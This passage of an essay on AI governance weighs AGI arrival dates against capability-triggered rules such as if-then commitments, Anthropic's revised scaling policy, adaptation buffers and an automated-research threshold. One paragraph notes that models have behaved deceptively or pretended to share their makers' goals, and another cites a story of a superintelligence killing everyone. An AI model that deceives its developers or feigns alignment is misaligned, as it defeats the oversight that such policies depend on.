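By 2035 much more could have changed. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a large language model, so the methods behind AI could be very different nine years later. A financial crash might have wiped out today's leading companies. American limits on chip exports would have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips. Weaker AI might already have pushed unemployment above 10%, which would make voters much more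 willing to regulate AI. Anyone forecasting AGI's effect on jobs would then have to account for the many losses that came before AGI.

People who expect later arrival to be safer usually think it would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI and governments more time to pass laws. It would also give weaker systems more chances to go wrong in ways that people notice and survive. Scott Alexander similarly thought that pauses are more likely in safer worlds because AI arrives later there and with more warning.

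But a late arrival could be worse. By then there would be more chips, so AI that could do AI research might improve faster than it would today. More companies and governments might be able to build it, which would make an agreement harder. Ord also worries that people who warn about AI could lose influence if many years pass without the changes they described. If the two risks in the example were reversed, at 10% early and 30% late, the same shift towards late arrival would raise the total risk from 16.2% to 20.2%. Nobody has data on which risk is higher. The argument that more time helps seems stronger to most people who work on AI safety, but it assumes that people would use the time well.

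Even if late arrival is safer, delaying an AI that is easy to build would probably leave the risk above 10%, though it could still be well below 30%. If AGI arrives late because it is hard to build, progress would be slow and people could adjust to each step. A government that imposes a delay gets the later date without the slow progress. When the delay ends, companies might know exactly what to do and have far more chips to do it with.

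### Rules that wait for a capability

Some plans try to avoid dates by responding to what AI can do. The best-known version is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. Later that year, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest in the idea from companies and governments.

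Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold of this kind for AI that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards include measures against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. They make sense whether AI crosses the threshold in 2027 or 2037, so people who disagree about the date can support the same rule. Karnofsky hoped that a promise to pause under stated conditions would also attract people who thought the risks were small, because they would expect those conditions never to arise.

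A company with such a rule still has to decide when to start work on the safeguards. If a security project takes two years and the company starts when its tests detect the dangerous capability, it will have to stop for two years or break its rule. To avoid that choice, it must start early, which requires a forecast. The useful date is the earliest reasonably likely one, not the median. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead each gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027. A company that shared their forecast and wanted a 90% chance of finishing a two-year project in time should have started by January 2025, 19 months before they published the forecast.

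Companies also have to keep the promise when it becomes hard to keep. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues similarly in its current policy that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise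 to follow alone.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Several commenters on the post thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had described the policy as binding, and another thought that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky replied that a new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally, and that the plan had depended on governments turning voluntary commitments into law. The 2024 report had also suggested "escape clauses", which would let a company abandon its commitments if a rival without any was close to building a more capable model. The company would also need a timing forecast to decide whether a rival was that close.

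Whether or not Anthropic broke a promise, it was able to change the rule before having to obey it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more broadly that if people had written such commitments in 2020, they might have promised to pause once AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and companies have not paused. These examples were chosen in hindsight, so they are weaker evidence than a real commitment from 2020 would be. But they show how people can get used to each warning sign as it arrives, which is a problem for any plan that waits for signs instead of dates.

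### Time to adapt

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has suggested that governments plan around "adaptation buffers", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models and when almost anyone can use it. At first, few people can use it because the best models are expensive to run and their makers control access. Governments and companies can use that time to fix vulnerable software, for example, or to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers.

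The length of the buffer depends on how quickly the ability becomes cheaper. If it costs $1 million to use at first and the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, the number of years until it costs $1,000 is

log(1,000,000 / 1,000) / log *f*

This buffer is 3 years if the price falls tenfold a year, and 6.3 years if it falls threefold. Like Alexander's "diffusion gap", it is a forecast of the time between two events, so a government can estimate it without knowing when the first will happen. The government then needs to compare that estimate with the time its preparations would take. If they would take five years, it can wait for the ability to appear if the price falls threefold a year, but must start beforehand if it falls tenfold.

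The buffer could end almost at once if someone stole a capable model or a company published one for anyone to download. A buffer also doesn't help when the first copy is dangerous. It can delay a terrorist who needs access to a model that can design a virus, but an AI that speeds up AI research has its main effect inside the company that built it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's story, the first superintelligence would kill everyone before anyone could adapt.

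### Crossing a threshold by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers this harder case. The company would reach it by building models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the doubling looked likely to lead to even faster progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, AI improves by a factor of nine. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, improving AI by a factor of 81 (9²).

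The second route applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November, the company relied on expectation when it said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was unsure (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research was heading.

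Letting expectations count makes sense because companies notice acceleration late. By the time a model's test scores show faster progress, researchers have done the work that produced it. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had happened to it before. A company that waits for clear evidence might therefore respond only after the most dangerous period has begun.

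But outsiders can't check a trigger that depends on a company's expectations. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic expects to accelerate progress, by how much or when. METR, which separately estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, had to leave out forecasts about future models because the company redacted them. Anthropic's commitment was supposed to spare people from arguing about when AI would become dangerous, but they now have to trust the company's private forecast of when that will happen.

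Measuring the past would not remove all judgement either. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the unredacted figures that the factor was 1.97, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish that from 2. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

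A threshold based on expected acceleration is easiest to defend when crossing it triggers a mild response. Anthropic's plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search those records for threats, and funding ambitious security research. These would be useful even if the acceleration never came, so a company would lose little by acting on a wrong forecast. It would lose far more from a long pause if the forecast were wrong, so it would probably want stronger evidence before starting one.

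### Preparing for early and late arrival

A plan can also include a date without depending entirely on it. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should prepare more for transformative AI arriving early than the probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least ready. Ord compares a minister who picks a comfortable date to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The volcano may stay quiet, but the mayor still has to prepare for an eruption. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, since the uncertainty will probably last until the changes are under way.

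Ord suspects that people who already work on AI's risks may instead be planning too much around early arrival. Many useful projects take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students, or rising through a government department. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI roughly a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book could then come too late, but it keeps 80% of the expected value it would have without that risk. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for early AI.

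Critics accept that forecasts should be broad but think most people in the field should focus on early arrival. They argue that early arrival is more dangerous, that few people are working on the problem yet, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. They also think that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse tends to be less true. Ord agrees that the field is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

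A simple comparison shows what the two sides disagree about. A quick project produces one unit of benefit whenever AI arrives. A slow project produces three units if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. If a unit is worth the same whether AI arrives early or late, the slow project is better when the chance of early arrival is below two-thirds. If the critics are right that work matters more when AI arrives early, and a unit is worth four times as much in that case, the expected values are as follows.

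| Chance of early arrival | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With the critics' fourfold weighting, the slow project is better only if the chance of early arrival is below one-third. Some critics think AI is about as likely as not to automate AI research completely within five years, so they should choose the quick project. Ord's 20% would still favour the slow one. Part of the dispute about strategy is therefore a disagreement about dates, although the two probabilities are not directly comparable, because automating AI research is an easier milestone than Ord's.

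Other critics think both sides neglect a third option, making AI arrive later. If AI is due in three years, a ten-year research programme won't finish in time, and slowing AI down may do more good than starting the research. Slowing it down would be a good use of effort if delay itself lowers the risk. It isn't enough that AI tends to be safer in worlds where it happens to arrive late.

The range of dates in this argument is smaller than it used to be. Ord cites Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a "short" forecast meant 10 to 20 years, and a "long" one meant no sign of AGI in the next 30. Many people with long forecasts now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the same forecast that once persuaded others to start preparing immediately.

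### Choices that need a date

Some decisions, such as training researchers, can't wait for a capability to appear because their results take too long. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032. The Metaculus median for general AI is April 2030, which implies a better than even chance that it arrives before the student finishes. The answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and less by 2032. The two forecasts define AGI differently, but they still support different career choices. The student might do useful research before finishing, which makes the doctorate less risky than Ord's book.

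The student only needs to know the chance that AGI will arrive before 2032. A forecaster who can't choose between 2040 and 2060 may still be able to say that this chance is low. But if a project takes longer to produce benefits, its value depends on later and less certain parts of the forecast.

The date matters especially for institutions because much of their benefit can come in the last years before AI arrives. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. An organisation that doubles in size every three years will reach half its expected size if AI arrives three years early, and a quarter if it arrives six years early. Delaying the launch by two years to get a better director makes sense if the founders expect AI in 20 years, but probably not if they expect it in five.

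The date also affects whom to persuade. If AGI is two years away, one of today's leading companies will probably build it, and the people who can influence its safety already work there or regulate it. If AGI is 15 years away, it could be built by a company that doesn't exist yet or a government that has no AGI project today. Teaching officials in several countries how AI works would then be more useful than getting to know the staff of one company.

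A large funder can support all of these at once and change the mix as forecasts change. A student has only one career and can't divide it among many possible dates in the same way, but some choices, such as learning skills that would be useful in either case, make it easier to change course.
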